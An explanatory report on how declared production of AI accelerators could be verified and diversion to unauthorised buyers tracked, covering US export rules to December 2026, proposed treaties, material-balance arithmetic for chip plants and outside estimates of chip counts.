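# Verifying declared production of AI accelerators and tracking their diversion to unauthorised buyers

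## What is declared, who checks it and why chips are controlled

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic that large AI systems need, mainly multiplying very large tables of numbers. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and B200, and AMD, Google and Huawei design others. Companies install accelerators by the thousand in data centres, and the number a company can use largely determines how large an AI system it can train. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted who may buy accelerators. Several proposed international treaties on AI would also have states count them.

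Export controls and treaties on AI chips both depend on declarations. Under export controls, a seller tells a government who the buyer is, and the buyer tells the seller where the chips will be installed and what they will be used for. Under a treaty, a state would report how many chips its factories had made. Checking these declarations means finding out how many chips left the factory and where they went.

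### One accelerator from design to data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 but owns no factory that could make it, so it sends the finished layout to TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). Nvidia's records at this stage are orders for a certain number of wafers by a certain date.

A wafer is a silicon disc, 30 centimetres across, on which TSMC prints the same pattern many times. Each copy is a die. The H100's die is unusually large, at about 8 square centimetres, so a wafer holds only about sixty, and some of those will not work. The share that works is the yield. TSMC logs every wafer through hundreds of process steps over roughly three months, then tests the dies and keeps a map of the good ones, so it knows how many wafers it started, how many it finished and how many usable dies came out. Outsiders can only estimate those figures, and foundries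 guard their yields closely.

The die still needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of it, and each has its own records of deliveries to each customer. HBM has had its own entries on the US control list since December 2024 (Covington, *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

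Die and memory meet at a packaging plant, which mounts them on a common base and tests the result. TSMC does much of this work itself; contractors known as packaging and test firms, or OSATs, do the rest. The plant records dies and memory stacks coming in, and finished packages and scrap going out. For a verifier this is a useful place, because two separate suppliers' delivery records ought to agree with one plant's output. (Foundries and OSATs also have duties to vet their customers, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) extended.)

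The finished accelerator, now with a serial number, goes to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro. A typical H100 server holds eight accelerators, and the maker's records can tie each accelerator's serial number to a server and each server to an order. Some servers go straight to the company that will run them. Others pass through a distributor or reseller, sometimes several, before they reach a data centre, whose operator has its own equipment list and electricity bills.

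Until a server leaves the assembly line, its records come from a few large firms and describe physical counts. Afterwards they are invoices, export filings and customs entries from many companies, and they record what those companies declared. Even honest commercial records can mislead about where chips are. Nvidia booked 104 billion dollars of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, according to The Independent Singapore's *Nvidia blocks chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia*, but that sum includes some sales to Taiwan and China, so it does not show how many chips are in Singapore.

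Governments of the countries that import the chips may have less information than the sellers. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told his parliament on 1 December 2026: "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of the importers so that customs officers could create records and watch for onward shipment, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. A few weeks earlier, he had said that data centres in Malaysia would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, as The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) mentions. Without import records, Malaysian officials who find accelerators in a building have no list to check them against.

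### The terms

*Declared production* is the output that a producer or state reports for itself. Nuclear inspectors distinguish between the *correctness* of a declaration, which means that what it reports is true, and its *completeness*, which means that it reports everything it should. If a plant makes 100,000 accelerators but reports 90,000, its declaration is incorrect. If a state accurately reports the output of three plants but runs a fourth in secret, its declaration is incomplete, even though each of the three reports is correct.

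An inspector can test whether a declaration is correct by comparing it with what is at the declared plant, but testing whether the declaration is complete means searching for undeclared production without an address to start from.

*Diversion* is the movement of a chip from its declared buyer, place or use to an unauthorised one. A chip can be diverted without crossing a border, for example by changing owner inside a data centre. US rules therefore cover "transfers (in-country)" as well as exports from the United States and "reexports", which are shipments from one foreign country to another. *Transshipment* is sending goods to their real destination through a third country. Much of it is lawful and ordinary, but it becomes a means of diversion when the papers list the stopover as the destination.

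A Chinese company that rents chips in a Malaysian data centre and uses them over the internet has moved no hardware, and the chips may be exactly where the buyer declared. US regulators treat this remote use as a separate problem from diversion, with its own limits.

Accelerators differ so much in power that a bare count of them says little, and analysts therefore often convert to the *H100-equivalent*, which expresses computing capacity as a number of H100s. There is more than one way to convert. The simplest uses the measure in the US rules, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so

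TPP of an H100 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

A B200 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000, compared with 15,800 for an H100, so it counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The latest US rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for remote computing. That equals about 760 H100s, close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA cites from TechCrunch.

The unit has weaknesses for verification. The H200 scores the same as the H100 although it has about three quarters more memory, which makes it better for many tasks. Analysts who weight memory, or who measure speed on lower-precision numbers, will get different ratios, so totals from two sources may not be comparable. A declaration of 1,000 H100-equivalents could describe 1,000 H100s or about 440 B200s. Inspectors count chips, so they would need the number of each model.

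### Export control and the proposed treaties

Under the export controls that exist today, one government, the United States, checks private sellers and buyers. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, decides whether a sale needs a licence based mostly on the item, the destination country, who will use it and for what. US rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so the US can regulate an accelerator that TSMC makes in Taiwan and someone else ships to Malaysia.

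In this system, exporters declare the buyer, destination and use for each transaction, but nobody has to publish a national total. BIS can then check whether the declaration is true. According to Morrison Foerster, cases begin with things like end-use checks (visits or inquiries to confirm that goods are where the buyer said), cargo detentions at ports and whistleblower reports. Cases can lead to subpoenas, fines, the loss of export privileges and prison. These tools work well against a company with offices and assets in the United States, but much less well against a shell company in a third country, where American officials depend on the host government's cooperation.

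A treaty on AI chips would work differently, but none exists. States would declare their stocks and production to one another, or to an international inspectorate, and then check each other's declarations. The party with a motive to cheat would be a government, which runs the customs service, licenses the factories and commands the police. It could order a foundry to keep two sets of books, which a smuggler cannot do. The other parties could not subpoena anyone and would have only the access the treaty gave them.

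The two settings also require different evidence. An export control office mainly needs to know whether a particular shipment went to a particular buyer, so partial information and a few good cases can be useful. A treaty that limited each state's computing power would require totals, which are accurate only if the count is complete. Such a treaty could also make more evidence available. A foundry has little reason today to show a foreign official its yield figures, but might have to if its own government had signed.

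### The American rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They applied chiefly to China and, according to the bureau's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), covered advanced computing chips and the computers that contain them. In a later notice, BIS said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

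The first rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower data exchange. On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced the data-exchange test with one for performance density, roughly processing performance per unit of chip area. It also extended the licence requirement to more countries to curb transshipment. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* says the requirement now extended to 43 countries.

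Exports to most of the world were still uncontrolled, so in January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any destination, with exceptions for trusted countries and buyers. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025) links this requirement directly to diversion, since chips could be sent on from the many countries that earlier rules did not cover. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. That month the Trump administration said it would not enforce it, citing harm to American innovation and to relations with partner countries. It promised a replacement, which came a year and a half later.

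Policy towards China itself then loosened. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would allow sales of some chips to approved Chinese customers. On the same day, Morrison Foerster notes, the Department of Justice announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network accused of smuggling or trying to smuggle at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. The policy formally changed on 13 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial, under which applications normally fail, with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or less powerful chips.

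The easing applies only to goods exported from the United States after testing by an independent laboratory there, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Shipments to China from any other country still face the presumption of denial. To qualify, chips from Taiwan must therefore pass through the United States, where a third party handles them before they leave, a step relevant to verification.

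BIS approved a large volume of shipments. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, a figure repeated in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). The figure counts approvals rather than deliveries, and it cannot be converted into H100-equivalents without a breakdown by model. Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200s, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

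An interim final rule, in force since 19 November 2026, replaces the worldwide framework. Such a rule binds companies before the public comments on it, and the comment period for this one runs until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the 2025 framework, which BIS says "has never been enforced", and adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals among preapproved entities only.

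Buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, but the exporter must still report the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company needs one for the same servers. The exemption depends on who owns the buyer, although the risk that BIS cites concerns the location. For American-owned sites, the government receives a report after a much lighter process, and how useful that report is depends on whether anyone checks it against the servers installed there.

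### December 2026

Law firms and news agencies reported no change to the rule in the first days of December. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026), dated 2 December, describes the same five countries and notes that qualifying shipments in transit on 19 November may arrive under the old terms until 21 December. The US had announced no exemption for Singapore, although a senior State Department official said on 1 December that Washington wanted the city to set the standard for trusted data centres, according to The Standard's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt server shipments to the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply.

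Congress may make further changes. Eastland reported on 4 December that leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, which has passed every year for half a century. None of them was law at that point. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act concerns chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act is the most relevant to diversion because it would have the Department of Commerce require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. In the week of Eastland's report, Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt software that can track their location.

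## Checking a factory's reported output

The tracking software that Nvidia wants its cloud customers to adopt works only on chips that have been sold and switched on. To learn how many chips exist, an inspector has to start at the plants that make them and check the numbers those plants report. No such inspection regime exists for AI chips, but several groups of researchers have proposed one, and nuclear inspectors have done comparable work on uranium and plutonium for more than fifty years.

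### From wafers to servers

One way to test a plant's figure is to calculate what it should have made from what went into it. Four equations follow an accelerator from the foundry to the server:

good dies = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield

packages started = good dies ÷ dies per package

accelerators = packages started × (1 − share lost in packaging)

servers = accelerators ÷ accelerators per server

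Take an invented plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month with 60 dies on each, or 600,000 dies. Its yield is 70%, so 420,000 of them work. It puts two dies in each package, as Nvidia does in the B200, and so starts 210,000 packages. It loses 5% of those in packaging and finishes 199,500 accelerators, enough for 24,937 eight-chip servers with four accelerators left over. (The equations ignore time. A wafer started in January leaves the foundry around April, so inspectors would have to match January's wafers with packages from the spring, or count the stock waiting in between.)

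Most of these numbers are fairly easy to establish. Dies per wafer and dies per package follow from the design, and wafers can be counted because they are large and foundries move them in numbered pods. Yield is harder to establish because it changes from month to month as engineers find and fix faults. If inspectors know the invented plant's yield only to within 3 percentage points, the true figure could be 73% rather than 70%. The plant could then make 18,000 more good dies a month than it declares, enough for 9,000 more packages and 8,550 more accelerators. If those were B200s, they would equal nearly 20,000 H100s a month.

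Counting memory stacks gives a more precise estimate of output. Each package in the example uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 210,000 packages use 1.68 million stacks. If inspectors know that consumption to within 1%, the uncertainty is 16,800 stacks, enough for 2,100 packages, or about 2,000 working accelerators. The design fixes the number of stacks per package, whereas yield drifts. To hide accelerators, the plant's operator would also need either falsified delivery records from the memory maker or an undeclared second source of memory.

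A cruder check needs no production records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use a plant's floor area, or the number of lithography machines in it, to put a ceiling on its output. (Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on the wafer, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light.) Suppose the invented plant has two such machines, each can make 86,400 exposures a month, and each wafer needs 15. The plant could then process at most 11,520 wafers a month. That is 1,520 more than it declares, enough for about 30,000 accelerators. A machine count would therefore expose a plant that reported half its output, but would miss one that hid a tenth.

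### The material balance

The other way to test a declaration comes from nuclear safeguards. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their uranium and plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check the accounts. The reasoning, as Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains it, is that an agency that can verify where all of a state's nuclear material is can also verify that none has gone into weapons. For each plant and each accounting period, inspectors work out a material balance:

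material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer would be zero if records were perfect and nothing had been stolen, but it never is in a plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, because every quantity on the right-hand side is measured with some error. Inspectors therefore compare the gap with its standard deviation, σ, which combines the errors of all the measurements. If they raise an alarm whenever the gap exceeds 1.65σ, they will get a false alarm about one time in twenty when nothing has been stolen. A theft must be about 3.3σ, twice the alarm threshold, to have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

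If a large plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to 1%, σ is 80 kilograms and 3.3σ is 264 kilograms. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. This is one reason the agency doesn't rely on accounting alone, but also puts material in containers that show tampering and watches storage areas with its own cameras. Baker notes that if neither shows any access, the last count still holds and nobody has to repeat it.

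Inspectors could run the same balance on memory stacks at the invented plant. The plant opens the month with 300,000 stacks, receives 1.7 million and closes with 320,000, so it has used 1.68 million. If it declares its output honestly, 1,596,000 of those stacks left in finished accelerators, 84,000 went into packages that failed, and the gap is zero. If it hides 2,000 accelerators and declares 197,500, the gap is 16,000 stacks. A 1% error on consumption gives a standard deviation of 16,800 stacks, which is larger than the gap, so the gap does not trigger an alarm. Triggering one would take a gap equivalent to about 3,300 accelerators, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting hidden output only if it reached about 6,600 accelerators in a month. If they had to rely on yield, those figures would be about 14,000 and 28,000.

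Chips are easier to account for than plutonium powder because people can count them. A packaging plant that scans every die and every stack should know its stock almost exactly. The 1% in the example applies to inspectors who only see delivery records and spot-check the shelves. Inspectors with full access to the scans could be much more accurate.

If accelerators were counted exactly, however, a dishonest plant could record 2,000 of them as failures instead of leaving them out of the books. The totals would still balance, and the packaging loss would rise from 5% to just under 6%, as it might in an ordinary bad month. Inspectors would therefore need to examine the failed packages. If 2,000 of the 12,500 reported failures are missing from the scrap store, a random check of 18 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. The plant's best response would be to replace the missing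 packages with dummies, so the inspectors would also need to confirm each package's identity.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has proposed a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would require states to treat every broken, defective or surplus AI chip as a working one until officials have overseen its destruction and issued a certificate. Nobody could salvage or resell the parts without permission.

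### How errors add up over a year

A margin of error of 2,000 accelerators a month may be tolerable if, as a share of output, it stays the same or shrinks over the year. Whether it shrinks depends on the kind of error. Random errors are independent from month to month, so they partly cancel, and over twelve months their total grows by a factor of √12, or about 3.5. Systematic errors go in the same direction every month, so their total grows by a factor of 12. The table treats each monthly margin in the example as one standard deviation.

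| What inspectors rely on | Accelerators in doubt, one month | One year, if errors are random | One year, if errors are systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, known to 3 points | 8,550 | 29,600 | 102,600 |
| Memory use, known to 1% | 2,000 | 6,900 | 23,900 |

Real errors are a mixture. If σ_r is the random part of the monthly error and σ_s the systematic part, then

σ for the year = √(12 σ_r² + 144 σ_s²)

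Suppose the 1% error on memory consists of a random part of 0.8% and a systematic part of 0.6% (these combine to 1% because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). Over a year, the random part contributes an error of about 5,500 accelerators and the systematic part about 14,400, which combine in the same way to about 15,400. The systematic part therefore accounts for most of the annual error, although it is the smaller part in any single month.

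A dishonest plant can deliberately introduce a systematic error. If it reports its yield as 3 percentage points too low from the first month, no month will stand out from the others. Over a year it could hide about 100,000 accelerators, or 4% of its output, and more months of the same data would not help inspectors detect this.

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by measuring yield themselves. If they watched the testing of 100 randomly chosen wafers each month, they would see 6,000 dies, and the statistical error on a 70% yield would be about 0.6 points. That would reduce the monthly margin from 8,550 accelerators to about 1,700, and the remaining error would be mostly random. Defects tend to cluster on particular wafers, so the real error would be somewhat larger. The main weakness is that the plant or its customer writes the test program and could set slightly stricter limits, so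 that good dies fail even with an inspector watching.

Combining the two methods barely improves precision. A weighted average of the original yield estimate and the memory estimate has a margin of error of about 1,940 accelerators a month, against 1,995 for memory alone. The yield estimate is still useful because an operator trying to cheat must then keep two sets of figures consistent, one of which belongs partly to another company.

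### What inspectors would need

The calculation starts with the foundry's wafer-start logs. Inspectors could compare these with purchases of blank wafers and with the counters on the lithography machines. They would also want to know which photomasks, the plates that carry the chip's pattern, the foundry used, because each chip design needs its own set. The calculation then uses the foundry's maps of good and bad dies, and the scrap.

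Deliveries of dies and memory to the packaging plant provide one check on its output. Deliveries of silicon or organic bases provide another, because most packages of this type sit on a single base. Server makers' records provide the final check.

A factory's records need to be checked against physical objects. Baker describes nuclear inspectors' methods for doing this as mostly simple. They look, count, measure with tape and tip cans to feel the weight. To detect subtler cheating, such as taking a little material from many cans, they use radiation detectors and laboratory samples. They choose items at random, arrive at short notice, and verify the plant's floor plan during construction so that they know where the doors are. Apart from radiation detection, chip inspectors could use nearly all of these methods.

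False records can still be useful, because a state that lies in detailed reports may contradict itself. Baker gives the example of Syria, which told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. A plant falsifying its reports would have many more chances to contradict itself if it had to report wafers, dies, stacks, scrap and serial numbers rather than a single total.

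Cameras and guards at the gates would cover the time between counts, but the nuclear precedents for this are weaker than they seem. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed about 30 monitors at each other's missile plants. The monitors checked whatever left through a few designated gates, with an X-ray scanner if necessary, and could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. Monitors at a chip plant would have to check small items too, because a bare die the size of the H100's weighs about a gram and a half. The silicon for 2,000 two-die accelerators weighs about six kilograms and would fit in a rucksack. Gate checks at a foundry would have to catch very small items, as those at a diamond mine do, and cameras would have to follow the dies from the test machine to the sealed box.

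The 2015 agreement with Iran may be a better nuclear precedent. Baker writes that under this agreement, the IAEA extended its safeguards to the places where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors there tracked manufactured equipment, and their methods included counting and numbering items.

Interviews could fill some of the gaps that cameras leave. Engineers on the line know when a batch went somewhere unusual or when the test limits changed for no clear reason, and a scheme involving thousands of chips a month would need quite a few of them to keep quiet.

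### Serial numbers

A balance compares totals, which a plant can make match by moving numbers between columns. A list of individual chips is harder to falsify. Chipmakers commonly use electrical fuses to burn an identifier into each die, often encoding which wafer it came from and its position there. An inspectorate with a copy of the wafer maps could look up any accelerator later found in a server. Finding a chip whose dies the foundry had listed as scrap would prove the declaration false and show which wafer to ask about.

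The proposals differ mainly in when the list begins and who keeps it. Under the MIRI draft treaty, states would have 120 days to register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, giving location, type, quantity and serial numbers where available, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and a central technical body would have to approve each transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes starting the list at manufacture. Each chip would receive a cryptographic identifier, which is much harder to copy than a printed number, and a central database would record its owners, transfers and declared use. This would be a chain of custody, an unbroken record of who held an object and when, like those police keep for evidence.

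Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest blockchain-based records. For a scheme of production quotas, they would have chipmakers enter every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger. The ledger stops people from altering an entry later, but a dishonest plant could still make a false entry to begin with. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore have inspectors compare the ledger with factory output and shipping data.

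### What the proposals require, and how feasible their authors think it is

The MIRI draft has the widest reach. Its Article VI would require monitoring of production from fabrication onwards, including memory and processor dies, testing, packaging and assembly, and of each new chip until it was installed in a declared facility. Production would stop wherever monitoring was not feasible, until it became so. This shifts the burden of proof to the state, because a state that obstructed inspectors would lose the plant's output. The treaty's governing council could also limit total annual production to prevent any state from building up a stockpile and then withdrawing. The draft leaves the monitoring methods, and the definitions of an AI chip and a production facility, to an unwritten annex.

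Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a system in which key firms would register their production facilities with a central verifier and document each transfer of components. Inspectors would use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits to establish that a plant had the capacity it claimed, fitted any agreed security features and did no unauthorised production. Wasil and colleagues would also have inspectors take sample chips, perhaps halfway through production, to check for such features. They suggest modelling the visit on inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, in which inspectors tour the plant, draw up a plan, physically inspect the site and then review its records.

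In the global registry that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, chipmakers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales. Inspectors would carry out regular and surprise audits and compare the reports with the foundry's output logs, customs and shipping papers, and what large cloud companies say they bought. The cloud companies' figures are valuable because these buyers have no obvious reason to help a foundry understate its output, unless they and the foundry belong to the same state.

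The researchers cited here are mostly optimistic about the feasibility of monitoring chip production. Scher and colleagues call monitoring of existing production "quite feasible", but note that China has its own emerging supply chain. Scher and Thiergart think new chips are comparatively easy to track because fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced ones. They warn, however, that many of the ideal technical tools for verifying AI agreements are years away, and that inspectors would need physical access to compensate. Al Ramiah and colleagues consider chain of custody feasible, but say it would have to be automated because millions of portable chips are made each year. Wasil and colleagues stress that inspections require the permission of the state under suspicion, and they list concealed manufacturing capacity as the obvious way to evade them.

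*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives the most cautious assessment. It rates the tracking of shipments through manufacturers and distributors "High" for technological readiness, meaning there are no technical hurdles. Surveillance and inspection of chip plants gets only "Medium", meaning that making it work in practice would take significant effort. Checking that new chips contain the agreed security hardware gets "Low", because there are no working prototypes.

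These judgements come from people who favour such agreements, and the five papers are not fully independent of one another. Scher and Barnett are each an author of three, and Al Ramiah and colleagues drew most of their mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. None of the papers estimates how accurately an inspector could count a plant's output or reports a trial at a working foundry.

### Whether a concentrated supply chain makes counting easy

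The optimism rests largely on the concentration of chip production. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three plants support the process used to make most AI chips. Memory production is equally concentrated, and they conclude that such a supply chain would be relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret.

Because production is concentrated, an inspectorate for AI chips might begin with a few dozen sites, compared with the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors. But the 8,550 accelerators in the example disappeared inside a single plant that the inspectors already knew about. The accuracy of their count there depends on what they are allowed to see and on what the plant does with its imperfect dies and its other products.

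Concentration makes commercial secrecy a bigger obstacle. A competitor could use yield data by product and month to work out how good a foundry's process is and what its chips cost to make, and TSMC's logs also cover other customers' designs. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would verify compliance in parallel, which would give Chinese officials a legitimate reason to request the records of a Taiwanese company whose processes Chinese foundries are trying to match. The draft cites an existing model for Taiwan's legal position. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. This model settles who may enter a factory but not which records they may read. Baker considers it unclear whether inspectors of AI hardware could protect trade secrets as well as nuclear inspectors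 have.

Inspectors could give up some of the sensitive data without losing much. In the example, the margin from memory deliveries was less than a quarter of the margin from yield, and counting memory stacks reveals little about how TSMC prints its dies. A reasonable compromise would be to not inspect the foundry's process records, count wafers as they leave, and concentrate on the packaging plant, though the foundry would still have to account for its scrap.

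Scrapped dies complicate checks on reported output because some may still be usable. Whether a die counts as good, and therefore what the yield is, depends on the product the company plans to make. Nvidia's full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, but the fastest version of the product uses 132 and a slower card uses 114. A die with 12 faulty blocks can therefore still become a top model, and one with 30 can become the slower card. If a tenth of the 180,000 dies that the hypothetical plant scraps each month could run at reduced speed, they would be enough for 8,550 extra accelerators, as many as a 3-percentage-point error in yield would hide. A state barred from buying better chips might want these slower ones.

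The MIRI rule on defective chips would close this gap if the annex applied it to bare dies as well as finished chips. The dies would be easy to store, since 180,000 of them weigh about 260 kilograms. But the foundry would have to report dies by grade and get permission to sell the lower grades, although such sales are now routine.

Mixed production lines weaken the machine-based checks most. Plants that make accelerators also make phone and laptop processors on the same equipment, so a count of lithography machines gives only an upper limit on the combined output of all these chips, and a foundry could report accelerator wafers as phone wafers. Scher and colleagues reply that the chips themselves are easy to tell apart. This is true of finished accelerators, which have memory stacks beside the processor, and fairly true of wafers, since one with sixty large dies looks very different from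 one with several hundred small ones. But inspectors would need to see the wafers or the masks, which requires access to lines that mostly serve customers outside AI.

The distinction is also unstable. Scher and colleagues write that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so their draft sets its limits on clusters by computing power. Some AI chips use no high-bandwidth memory. The first chip from the American company Groq, for example, kept its memory on the die. If a treaty counted memory stacks, designers would have a reason to build more chips like this, and the most accurate check in the example would miss them.

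Verifying that a plant makes nothing would be much easier than checking its reported output. Barnett and colleagues rate the verified shutdown of a chip plant "High", since satellite images and electricity use would show whether it was running. Scher and colleagues name a ban on all new AI chips as the fallback if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible. Even under such a ban, inspectors would have to confirm that plants still making phone chips made no accelerators.

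## Estimating output without the producer's help

No foundry has given an AI inspectorate access to its logs, so the number of accelerators in existence has to be estimated from outside. The most detailed public count comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, and people who study treaty enforcement already rely on it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI for a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and reports that it traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, according to the paper, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

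### Chips or H100-equivalents

The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents rather than chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents, over 10 million of them from 2025 alone. The ownership figures are also consistent with that unit. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or 14.3 million of the 20.2 million. Adding 0.55 million H100-equivalents for xAI and 0.85 million for the cloud company CoreWeave gives 15.7 million.

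The slip matters to inspectors, because they count objects. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei shipped about 1.25 million Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 2025, which is already more than the 1.12 million "chips" in all Chinese hands. They enter the total as about 710,000 because an Ascend is slower than an H100. Nvidia's Blackwell chips push the other way, since each counts as more than two. (Epoch AI compares peak speeds on 8-bit numbers, which, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes, usually gives much the same ratios as total processing performance.)

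The total also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the count launched in January 2026. Going by the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, the five largest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 alone. That is more than a fifth of everything in the count, so a treaty that used a three-month-old figure as its baseline would leave out a large number of chips.

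### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia makes most of the world's AI computing capacity, and it publishes its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI turns that revenue into chips:

chips of one model = compute revenue × share from hardware × share from that model ÷ average price

From February 2024 to January 2025, Nvidia's compute revenue was $102.3 billion. If 97% of it came from hardware, the H100 and its successor the H200 brought in 80% of that, and they sold for $28,200 on average, then Nvidia sold about 2.8 million of these chips. That is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of 2.7 million for 2024. But Nvidia does not publish the price, which Epoch AI puts between $25,000 and $32,000 for that year. The lower price gives 3.2 million chips and the higher one 2.5 million. Some of the price range depends on how the price is defined, because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete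 servers, which cost more per chip.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later gave shipment figures that can be used to test the model. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwells, excluding China. According to the small print on his slide, the Blackwell figure counted dies, two to a package, so the company had shipped 3 million packages. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hoppers, about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too low. That is good for an outside estimate, but the Blackwell shortfall is 460,000 accelerators, or more than a million H100-equivalents.

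Google needs a different approach because until the end of 2025 it kept its accelerators, called TPUs, for itself and rented them out. It buys them through the chip company Broadcom, which does publish accounts. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Roughly 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Epoch AI assigns about $12 billion to Google. It then works out the price from the cost of the parts:

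price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

The production cost depends on die size, wafer price, the amount of memory and packaging cost. Analysts can find the die size and memory through a teardown, which means buying a chip and cutting it open. They cannot determine Broadcom's margin this way. Epoch AI puts that margin between 50% and 65%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make would sell for between $2,000 and about $2,860. For the newest TPU in the count, Epoch AI estimates a median price of $12,000, while one semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

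### Counting inputs, sites and shipments

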